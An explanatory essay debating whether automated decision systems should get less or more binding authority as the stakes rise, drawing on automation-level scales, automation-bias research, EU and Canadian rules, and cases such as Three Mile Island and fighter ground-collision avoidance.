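# Should machine authority shrink or grow as the stakes of a decision rise?

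## What it means for a machine to decide, advise or block

An automated decision system is a device or program that makes a decision or helps a person make one. Examples include the cameras that call a tennis ball in or out, software that compares a new prescription with a patient's allergies, and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing computer code. Whoever installs such a system must decide how much its output should count. The output can be an opinion that a person may ignore, an order that takes effect unless someone steps in, or a decision that nobody can reverse in time. A system's machine authority is its position on that range.

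Many organisations decide how much authority to give a machine by how much harm a mistake would do. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, sorts decisions into four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. In a checklist, the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), likewise asks for stricter human oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

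Other systems give the machine more authority as the stakes rise. Prescribing software may let a doctor dismiss a mild warning but block an order that could kill the patient. A warship's crew ordinarily chooses its targets, but a defensive gun may fire by itself at a missile seconds from impact. People who defend reducing machine authority at high stakes and people who defend increasing it both argue that grave mistakes are the most important to prevent.

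### The ten-level scale

Engineers have graded machine authority since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles whose mechanical arms a person worked from a distance, with a computer doing part of the job. The ten-level scale of automation began in that report. A later version appears in FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. In plain words, from the bottom up:

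1. The system gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action once the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its program finds this necessary.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

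The most important distinction here is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the machine's output is *advisory* because it takes effect only if a person agrees. For example, a route planner proposes one road and the driver takes another. From level 6, the output is *binding*, meaning that it takes effect without a person's agreement, as when a bank's fraud filter declines a customer's card at the till.

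Among binding systems, a higher level on the scale does not always mean more authority. A spam filter acts first and reports afterwards, if at all, but the message stays in a folder for weeks, where the recipient can retrieve it. A control-room program that allows four seconds for a veto ranks lower on the scale but leaves less time to correct it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only watch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the approver level as one where the agent turns to the user only in specified risk scenarios, so the level's definition already includes a rule about stakes. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision,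 separate from capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before every step while a weak one runs unattended on a simple job.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected, in a 2020 paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, that a single ladder of automation covers only cases in which more automation means less human control. Anti-lock brakes automate the pumping of the brake but give the driver more control of the car. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

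### Four stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next. (The cost of a bad outcome enters their model as a secondary criterion for setting the levels.)

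An experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, illustrates the stages. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. One group worked without help. A second had a program that named the fault and left the rest to them, which is automation of analysis. For a third group, the program also listed the right steps, which extended the automation to choosing. For the last group, it also carried out the steps once the student confirmed.

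The stages show why saying "the machine only advises" can mislead: software may have selected the data, drawn the inferences and discarded most of the options before the advice reaches a person. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Durham, England, where in 2017 the police adopted a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. These categories are coarser than a *risk score*, a number computed from a person's record that estimates the chance of some future event. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence of deference than it may seem, because an officer and an accurate tool would often agree anyway. Still, EDPS draws a sensible rule from such cases, which is that an organisation should treat a system as if it acted alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

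### Overrides, hard stops and challenges

An *override* is a person's decision to depart from what the machine recommends or has done, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. Designers can make overrides easy or hard. The literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops from hard stops in medical software. A *soft stop* shows a warning that the doctor usually only has to acknowledge. A *hard stop* is a block that the user cannot dismiss alone. For example, the doctor may have to consult a pharmacist before the order can proceed.

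Hard stops fit badly on the ten-level scale, where the machine proposes and the person consents or vetoes. A hard stop reverses these roles, and the machine can only block a person's order, not write one itself.

In a *challenge system*, a person decides first, and an affected party may then ask for a binding machine ruling. Major League Baseball uses one for balls and strikes. The umpire calls the pitch, and a player who disagrees can request a ruling from the camera tracking system.

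All these devices depend on how people treat a machine's output, and people trust it both too much and too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2023 study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggested rating was wrong.

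Much of this seems to happen because people don't check. Manzey and colleagues report two earlier experiments with a similar life-support task in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally not checked it properly against the available readings, and only a minority of the people who checked everything made the mistake. In the 2012 experiment, the bias appeared whichever of the three aids the students had, so leaving the repair to humans did not remove it. The evidence on this point is mixed, though. In a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing.

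*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human judge to a machine that one knows to be more accurate. For example, a shopkeeper sees a stock-forecasting program overshoot once and goes back to ordering by feel, although the program has been more accurate than she has over the year. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper, used broader terms, calling too much reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*.

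People may override a machine's warnings often without being averse to machine advice, since ignoring a warning that is usually wrong can be good judgement. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but also evidence that many prescribing alerts had little clinical relevance.

### How fewer errors can mean more serious ones

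A decision about whether to act can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is acting when one should not, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, and a *miss* is failing to act when one should, as when the detector stays silent during a fire. The two trade off against each other. The FAA standard warns that a system designed to avoid every miss will probably produce frequent false alarms, leading users to ignore it or switch it off. It adds that even a very sensitive warning system will inevitably produce false alarms when the dangerous event is rare.

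Suppose a gas company takes 1,000 calls a month from people who smell gas, and 20 of those calls are about real leaks. Either its dispatchers or a program can decide whether to send a crew. A third policy, never sending a crew, serves as a baseline.

| Who decides | Needless trips (false alarms) | Missed leaks (misses) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Program | 30 | 6 | 36 |
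| Nobody: no crew ever goes | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The program makes just over a third as many errors as the dispatchers (it is right on 96.4% of calls, and they are right on 89.9%), but it misses six leaks for every one they miss. Crews would still prefer the program, because about a third of its trips find a leak, compared with a sixth of the dispatchers' trips. Ignoring every call would be the most accurate policy, at 98%, but plainly the most dangerous, because it would miss every leak.

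Counting errors is misleading here because it gives a wasted trip and a missed leak the same weight. Suppose a missed leak is *k* times as bad as a wasted trip. The dispatchers' 100 wasted trips and one missed leak then add up to a harm of 100 + *k*, and the program's 30 wasted trips and six missed leaks add up to 30 + 6*k*. The company should prefer the program if *k* is below 14 and the dispatchers if it is above 14. If a missed leak can level a house, *k* is far above 14, and the program is worse even though it makes fewer errors. Accuracy figures don't show how many *serious errors*, meaning wrong decisions with grave consequences, a system makes.

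Instead of picking one decider, the company could send a crew whenever either the dispatcher or the program calls for one. The program's "send" would then be binding, but its "don't send" would have no effect. The company would miss at most one leak and make between 100 and 130 needless trips, depending on how much the two sets of false alarms overlap. This arrangement may well produce the most errors of any considered here, but it cannot miss more leaks, the more serious error, than the dispatchers would alone.

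The gas company is a simple case because only the misses are grave. Elsewhere a false alarm can be the serious error, as when an air-defense battery fires at an airliner or a court jails someone who would have done no harm.

### Three things inside "stakes"

The number *k* represents the stakes, meaning the harm a wrong decision would cause. "Stakes" covers at least three separate quantities.

The stakes of a decision depend partly on the size of the possible harm, in lives, money or days in a cell, and partly on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank that wrongly freezes ten thousand accounts causes a lot of trouble but can fix most of it by the evening, whereas a program that deletes a family's only photographs does a smaller harm that nobody can repair. The Canadian directive describes its levels partly in these terms, from impacts that are "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible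 and perpetual" at Level IV. On its scale, size and permanence rise together. They often do in practice, but the bank and photographs examples would be hard to place on that scale.

The stakes of a decision also depend on whose harm counts. When a court wrongly releases a defendant, a future victim may be harmed, whereas wrongful detention harms the defendant. Two people can agree on every probability in the case and still disagree about which mistake is more serious, because they are counting harm to different people.

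Official schemes tend to combine all this into one figure. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that assigns the directive's levels, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The 20 questions on impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests, duration and reversibility, carry at most 52 points, while questions about the system's data carry up to 55. A project with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. A real project would also score points on other questions, but the example shows that a single "impact level" can reveal rather little about the harm from one wrong decision.

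### The two designs

In a *decreasing-authority design*, the machine has binding authority over low-stakes decisions and advises on high-stakes ones. In an *increasing-authority design*, it advises on low-stakes decisions or has no role in them, and it has binding authority over high-stakes ones. The table gives an example of each design from four fields. Some are in daily use, and others exist mainly as proposals.

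| Field | Decreasing authority | Increasing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Cameras settle every tennis line call; only officials can disqualify a player | An umpire calls each pitch; cameras settle the calls that players think worth a challenge |
| Medicine | Software signs off clearly normal chest X-rays and flags the rest for a radiologist | Prescribing software warns about mild risks and puts a hard stop on dangerous orders |
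| Courts | A low risk score releases people on minor charges; on grave charges the score only informs the judge | A high risk score bars release until a judge holds a hearing; lower scores are only advice |
| Weapons | A drone navigates by itself and proposes targets to an operator | A ship's close-in gun fires by itself at incoming missiles; the crew chooses all other targets |

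## The case that machine authority should shrink

People who think machines should have less authority as the stakes rise rarely object to automation itself. They will let software sort the mail or approve a small refund, and they welcome its advice on more serious decisions.

Parasuraman and colleagues gave engineers a procedure that leads to such designs. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each of the four stages of a decision, then considers how those levels would affect the workload, understanding of the situation, checking habits and skills of the people working with the machine. If the effects are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the machine is and how harmful a wrong outcome would be. The paper defines risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability.

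The machine can make all the low-risk choices, since an operator who had to make them would have no time for the important ones. On high-risk choices, the machine should at most suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale. This limit applies to choosing and acting, so the machine may still do most of the gathering and analysis of information.

The paper makes an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. When instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core and shut it down without anyone's consent. US weapons policy makes a similar allowance for defence against sudden attack. The exception is broad, because many grave decisions are also urgent.

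### Five arguments

Severe cases are rare, so a machine's makers have few of them to learn from or test on. A program that has read 10,000 ordinary chest X-rays and a dozen showing a torn aorta can have a superb overall record that gives little evidence of how well it detects torn aortas. The argument assumes that skill on common cases does not carry over to rare ones. Aviation lends this some support. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that programmers cannot plan for every event and that most accidents are "edge cases" nobody anticipated. But people also get little practice at rare emergencies, so the argument favours a human decider only if people are better than the machine at judging cases unlike those they have seen before.

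Grave cases may also involve facts that are not among the model's inputs. A risk score computed from age and criminal record stays the same when a judge learns that the defendant can no longer walk. This argument assumes that such facts are more common in grave cases and that the person can tell which of them matter.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, makes a business version of this argument. It draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and it classifies decisions by risk, which includes how hard an error is to reverse, and separately by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the answer open. At One New Zealand, a phone company, an AI agent recommends how to manage power across the network, but people decide, because the choice trades reliability against cost and customers' experience. The company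 lets agents upgrade customers' plans within set limits because that task is well defined, even though the briefing classes errors there as costly. So the argument from unseen facts applies to unclear decisions, which include many, but not all, high-stakes ones.

Another worry is that one machine repeats the same error across many cases. Suppose 100 hospitals each use their own method to decide who needs intensive care, and each method has an independent 5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. On average, five hospitals will have a flawed method, and the chance that more than 15 do is below one in 10,000. Now suppose all 100 buy the same program, which also has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. The average is still five, but there is now a 95% chance that no hospital has the flaw and a 5% chance that every hospital does.

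This counts against the program only if a hundred failures at once are worse than the same number scattered over time and place. They probably are, if a failing hospital normally relies on its neighbours. However, a shared flaw needs only one repair once somebody finds it, though finding it can take a while. Elish recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s, whose software error led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public learned of them nearly two years after the first.

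One argument for shrinking machine authority as the stakes rise is that some harm is irreversible. Repairing a machine doesn't help a patient who has already had an overdose. Asking a person to approve a decision takes time, but the delay is more worthwhile when the action is permanent, because information that arrives afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year, applied a similar idea when it designed its claims software in 2018. The software can approve straightforward claims but passes doubtful ones to staff, so only a person can decline a claim and leave someone injured without cover.

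The insurer could do this because one of the two possible errors was plainly worse, and waiting for a member of staff did limited harm. For a stroke patient, the harm from waiting is irreversible. The argument for leaving the decision to a person therefore holds only where there is a safe default.

Finally, someone must answer for a grave decision, by giving reasons to the people it hurt and facing discipline or a court if the reasons were bad. Elish criticizes how people assign blame after accidents but accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. The argument assumes that the accountable person must be present when the decision is made, which can be contested. The company One New Zealand puts no AI agent into service without a named business owner. Its chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that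 reconciles accounts, but presumably did not approve each entry. Defenders of human decision accept this arrangement for ledgers. Their objection to extending it is moral, so accuracy figures cannot settle it. They hold that a man facing prison is owed reasons by someone who weighed his case, not by the executive who bought the software.

### Article 22 and Article 14

European Union law contains two versions of the view, and they differ in how much they ask of the human.

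Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is an automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the result. Because the article does not cover trivial decisions, it limits machine authority only when the stakes are higher, though the exceptions leave large gaps.

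Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could hope to escape it by having a clerk approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to replace the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may decide by machine alone. The contract exception would then apply even where a human could have made the same decision. Member governments agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules,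 according to *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb. The original wording stands until Parliament and the member governments agree on a text.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight required depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

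These requirements don't oblige a person to approve each output, so a system that acts by itself can comply if somebody is able to step in. The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators may waive this for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

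These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through an amending regulation. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) notes that the amendments kept the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Companies are preparing to meet Article 14's design standard, but regulators cannot yet enforce it.

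### Why supervisors stop supervising

Both articles rely on a person who is paying attention. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why that person may not be. Organisations install a machine because it decides faster or better than people do, and then ask people to check its decisions. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. The skills needed to take over from the machine also fade from lack of use.

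Later research also found that as a machine improves, its supervisors come to assume it will be right and turn to their other work. In experiments, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often. Training does little to reduce this complacency, and experts are about as prone to it as novices.

In a hypothetical example of how this affects a safety case, each machine handles 10,000 grave decisions under a human supervisor. An expert working alone would get 50 of them wrong.

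| Machine's error rate | Errors made | Share the supervisor catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The middle machine is ten times as accurate as the top one, but the combined result hardly improves because the supervisor has relaxed. A manager who expected the supervisor to keep catching 90% of errors would have predicted ten errors instead of 80, and would have thought the system safer than the expert. The bottom machine makes fewer errors than the expert even without help from its supervisor.

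For reasons like these, a growing number of human-factors researchers have concluded, some reluctantly, that a machine should not take over a high-stakes decision unless it is clearly better than a proficient person. They don't think it is enough for the machine to be about as good, even with a human watching. If the machine isn't clearly better, they would rather split the task, giving it only the parts it does almost perfectly and leaving the person with real work. A tool known to be mediocre can also be useful as a second opinion, because nobody is tempted to trust it blindly.

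This objection supports shrinking machine authority at high stakes only while the machine falls short of the threshold. Once a machine clears it, the objection no longer applies, however grave the decision. Someone who believes that a person must answer for a prison sentence will still object, so the two kinds of defender could come to disagree as machines get better.

Some measures can keep supervisors alert. In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that making participants accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias. Planting errors for the supervisor to find looks promising but has had less testing. Adding a second supervisor doesn't seem to help, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. This is a reason for Article 14 to require that the two people checking a face match do so separately.

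### Does the human safeguard work?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that put a person in charge of government software. Green finds that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools because nominal human oversight looks like a safeguard.

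One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. The court relied on judges' discretion to contain the tool's defects, without first establishing whether warnings change how judges use a score, which is an empirical question. Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Governments have nonetheless kept writing rules that rely on human oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in the current wave of US public-sector policy.

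Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Green's argument refutes the idea that a human signature makes a bad tool safe, but he does not conclude that the software should decide by itself. He proposes that an agency show evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public then review the case before the agency adopts the tool. A tool that failed could not be used even to give advice.

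Defenders also suggest that officials record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should reduce deference, but it gives up much of the tool's benefit, since an official who must first decide unaided is barely using it.

Elish objects that when a machine fails, a human operator with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment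 in 2023.

One reply is that the operator is not always blamed. By the time the press reported the Therac-25 case, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. Defenders add that the Uber driver was there to monitor the car rather than to make decisions. They would fix responsibility without control by giving the person control, meaning time, information and a real power to refuse.

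Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for those who want machine authority to shrink as stakes rise. In normal flight, the Airbus's computers override any pilot input that would endanger the plane. In 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and those protections lapsed. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and about four minutes later the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The press blamed the crew, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. The machine was in charge during routine flight and people took over when it became dangerous, which is close to what shrinking machine authority would mean in practice. Defenders can answer that they never meant a handover in mid-emergency to pilots who had mostly been monitoring. They want a person involved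 from the start, in decisions that leave time to think.

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, even though its operators had time to think. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators shut them off because they believed there was too much water in the system. They had no gauge that showed the water level directly. A presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish reasonably blames the control room more than the crew, but the exception for split-second emergencies does not cover this case, because the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours.

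## The case that machine authority should grow

At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps worked correctly and people switched them off. Those who want machine authority to grow with the stakes see many accidents this way. Where a mistake would be severe, they would make the machine's decision binding if it is measurably more accurate than a person, or if it can act in time when a person cannot. They accept that machines make mistakes, but they think relying on the more error-prone decider is worst when the decision is grave.

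The view draws on three claims: formulas predict better than experts, people reject good machines most often when the outcome matters, and some disasters leave no time for a person to act. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### What a better prediction is worth

Suppose an expert is wrong in 40% of cases and a formula in 30%. Over 100 decisions, the formula prevents ten mistakes. If each mistake costs €50, that saves €500, and if each mistake kills someone, it saves ten lives. In general, the formula saves (*h* − *m*) × *L* per decision, where *h* and *m* are the human's and the machine's error rates and *L* is the loss from an error. As long as the gap between the error rates stays the same, the saving grows with *L*.

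The evidence for such a gap is old. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction: an expert can think them over, or a formula can combine them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recount that about 20 studies existed at the time, and that the formula did as well as the experts or better in all of them. (Meehl had scored one for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

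The earliest study, from 1928, followed 3,000 people paroled from prisons in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but markedly worse at predicting who would fail. For a board worried mainly about future victims, paroling someone who will fail is the more serious error, and the count was better at avoiding it.

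A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a wider gap. A 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while psychiatrists identified 52% and 49%. Many of the scale's items were a psychiatrist's impressions. People may therefore be good at gathering information but bad at combining it, so the finding doesn't favour removing them from the work.

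In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a review of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 64 of the studies, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. A clear difference was one about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, even though the experts had more information in most of the studies. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field in which experts have an advantage.

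This is strong evidence about prediction in general but weaker evidence about grave decisions. Grove and Meehl would count ties in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. That makes sense for college admissions, but when someone may go to prison, saving the cost of a judge's time is a poor reason to prefer a formula that is no more accurate. The review also relied on measures such as hit rates. By that measure, the gas company's program would have beaten its dispatchers even though it missed more leaks.

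Defenders can reply that a formula is easier to adjust for the stakes. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a caller has a real leak, and a missed leak is *k* times as bad as a wasted trip. Sending a crew wastes a trip with probability 1 − *p*, while not sending one misses a leak with probability *p*. The company should therefore send a crew whenever *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). If a missed leak is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold is about 2%. A manager can enter that number into a program, but a dispatcher who is told to "be more careful" has no comparable setting. The threshold is only useful if the estimates are sound, however. If 5% of the calls that the program rates at 1% are real leaks, the company will miss too many, and rare disasters provide few cases for checking the estimates.

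### The prisoner and the broken leg

Grove and Meehl think that the compromise of letting the formula advise and the expert decide avoids the question. If a formula predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. When the formula only advises, the expert settles every such disagreement, so the advice helps only if experts can tell when to defer to it.

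Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a grave decision concerns one person. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whose captor makes him play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has a single live round in its six chambers and the other has five. The prisoner will never repeat the choice, but he would be foolish to think the odds don't matter. Grove and Meehl do concede that it is a real difficulty that a patient's odds depend on which group of similar patients we use for comparison.

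Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one, but anyone can tell that the injury will probably keep him at home.

The broken-leg example supports the argument from unseen facts only when the facts are easy to verify and almost settle the matter. A parole officer's sense that a prisoner has "turned a corner" meets neither condition. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Whether that is also true of judges who see risk scores is a separate empirical question. A sensible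 system that gives machines more authority as stakes rise could let people override the machine for a written list of checkable facts, though nobody can list every such fact in advance.

### Do people reject the machine when it matters most?

If people used good advice whenever the stakes were high, there would be less need to make it binding. Filiz, Judek and colleagues tested whether people do this in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023). They asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and choose whether a human expert or an algorithm would perform a service. They told all the students that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Students received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average.

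Each student saw one of six services. Three could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to think harder about the grave tasks and so to choose the algorithm more often, but 49.3% chose the human expert for those tasks, compared with 29.2% for the trivial ones. They call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

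Reading a brain scan differs from choosing a recipe in more than severity, which weakens the comparison. The grave tasks raised moral questions that the trivial ones didn't. Students may also have doubted that a driverless car was better than a driver, despite what the instructions said, while computer weather forecasts were already familiar. The students' own ratings didn't separate the groups very neatly. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the gravity of recipes at 7.9 on average and that of criminal files at 8.7.

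*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, cleaner test by some of the same researchers. For a single business decision, 150 students chose between a management consultant and a computer program, again with success rates of 60% for the human expert and 70% for the program. Half of the students read that the outcome would barely affect the company, and the other half read that failure could destroy it. In the first group, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% in the second.

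The difference is in the predicted direction but narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It comes entirely from the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% in the low-stakes group to 36.2% in the high-stakes group. Among the other 51 students, it fell from seven of 23 to six of 28. These numbers are too small to show a real reversal, but they are a reason not to treat the effect as settled.

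Even at face value, the effect does less harm than the word "tragedy" suggests. If everyone in the first experiment had chosen the algorithm, 70% of the services would have succeeded. The students' actual choices imply a success rate of about 65% for the grave tasks and 67% for the trivial ones. A loss of five percentage points is serious if the task is reading scans for tumours, but only two of those points arise because students avoided the algorithm more when the stakes were higher.

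The students also had the same small sum at stake in every condition, so neither experiment shows how people behave when they would bear a grave loss themselves. Someone who prefers a human expert for a criminal case may want a person who can be held responsible for the result, but the payment scheme counts a choice made for that reason as an error. The experiments give some support to the claim that people avoid better machines when it matters most, but they don't show that it would be right to overrule those people.

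### When nobody has time to decide

The argument from time is the strongest of the three, partly because it doesn't depend on the machine having better judgement. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, discusses an airliner that loses an engine while accelerating for take-off. Under a simple rule, the pilots should stop if the airliner is below a certain speed, known as V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. But they may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false.

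Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, modelled the choice between human and automatic control in such cases. The central quantity is the *time window*, the period after something goes wrong in which a correction still works. A person should have control if they can respond effectively within that window, and otherwise control should pass to the machine. For the take-off decision, Inagaki concluded that authority should move between the pilot and the computer depending on the situation.

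A simplified example shows why. Suppose that doing nothing is disastrous, that a pilot who reacts in time makes the right choice 99% of the time, and that a computer always reacts in time and is right 95% of the time. The pilot does better only if the chance of reacting in time is above about 96% (95 divided by 99). If that chance is 50%, the pilot succeeds just under half the time, so the computer is much safer despite its worse judgement. Many human-factors researchers favour the rule that a machine must be clearly better than a proficient person, but that rule is too strict here unless "better" includes reacting in time.

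If people have to call on the machine themselves, they may not do so when they need help. The engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that someone with enough spare attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task without it. In one experiment that Inagaki describes, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. The laboratory results are mixed, however. In another experiment, people managed their resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to use the automation.

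The time people have to respond to a warning varies a lot. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues its advice to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that pilots should respond within five seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and the driver may have had no training. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger in cars than in airliners.

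The argument from lack of time doesn't cover every case in which advice fails, though. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance systems had told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. They had time to obey the machine but trusted the wrong source. A binding system might have prevented the collision, but the case for one would have to rest on the machine's accuracy rather than on a lack of time.

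### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can make them faint, or they may lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in September 2014. As Inagaki describes the basic design, it works in steps:

1. The computer predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground.
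2. If so, it gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning.
3. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the computer does nothing more.
4. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft clear.

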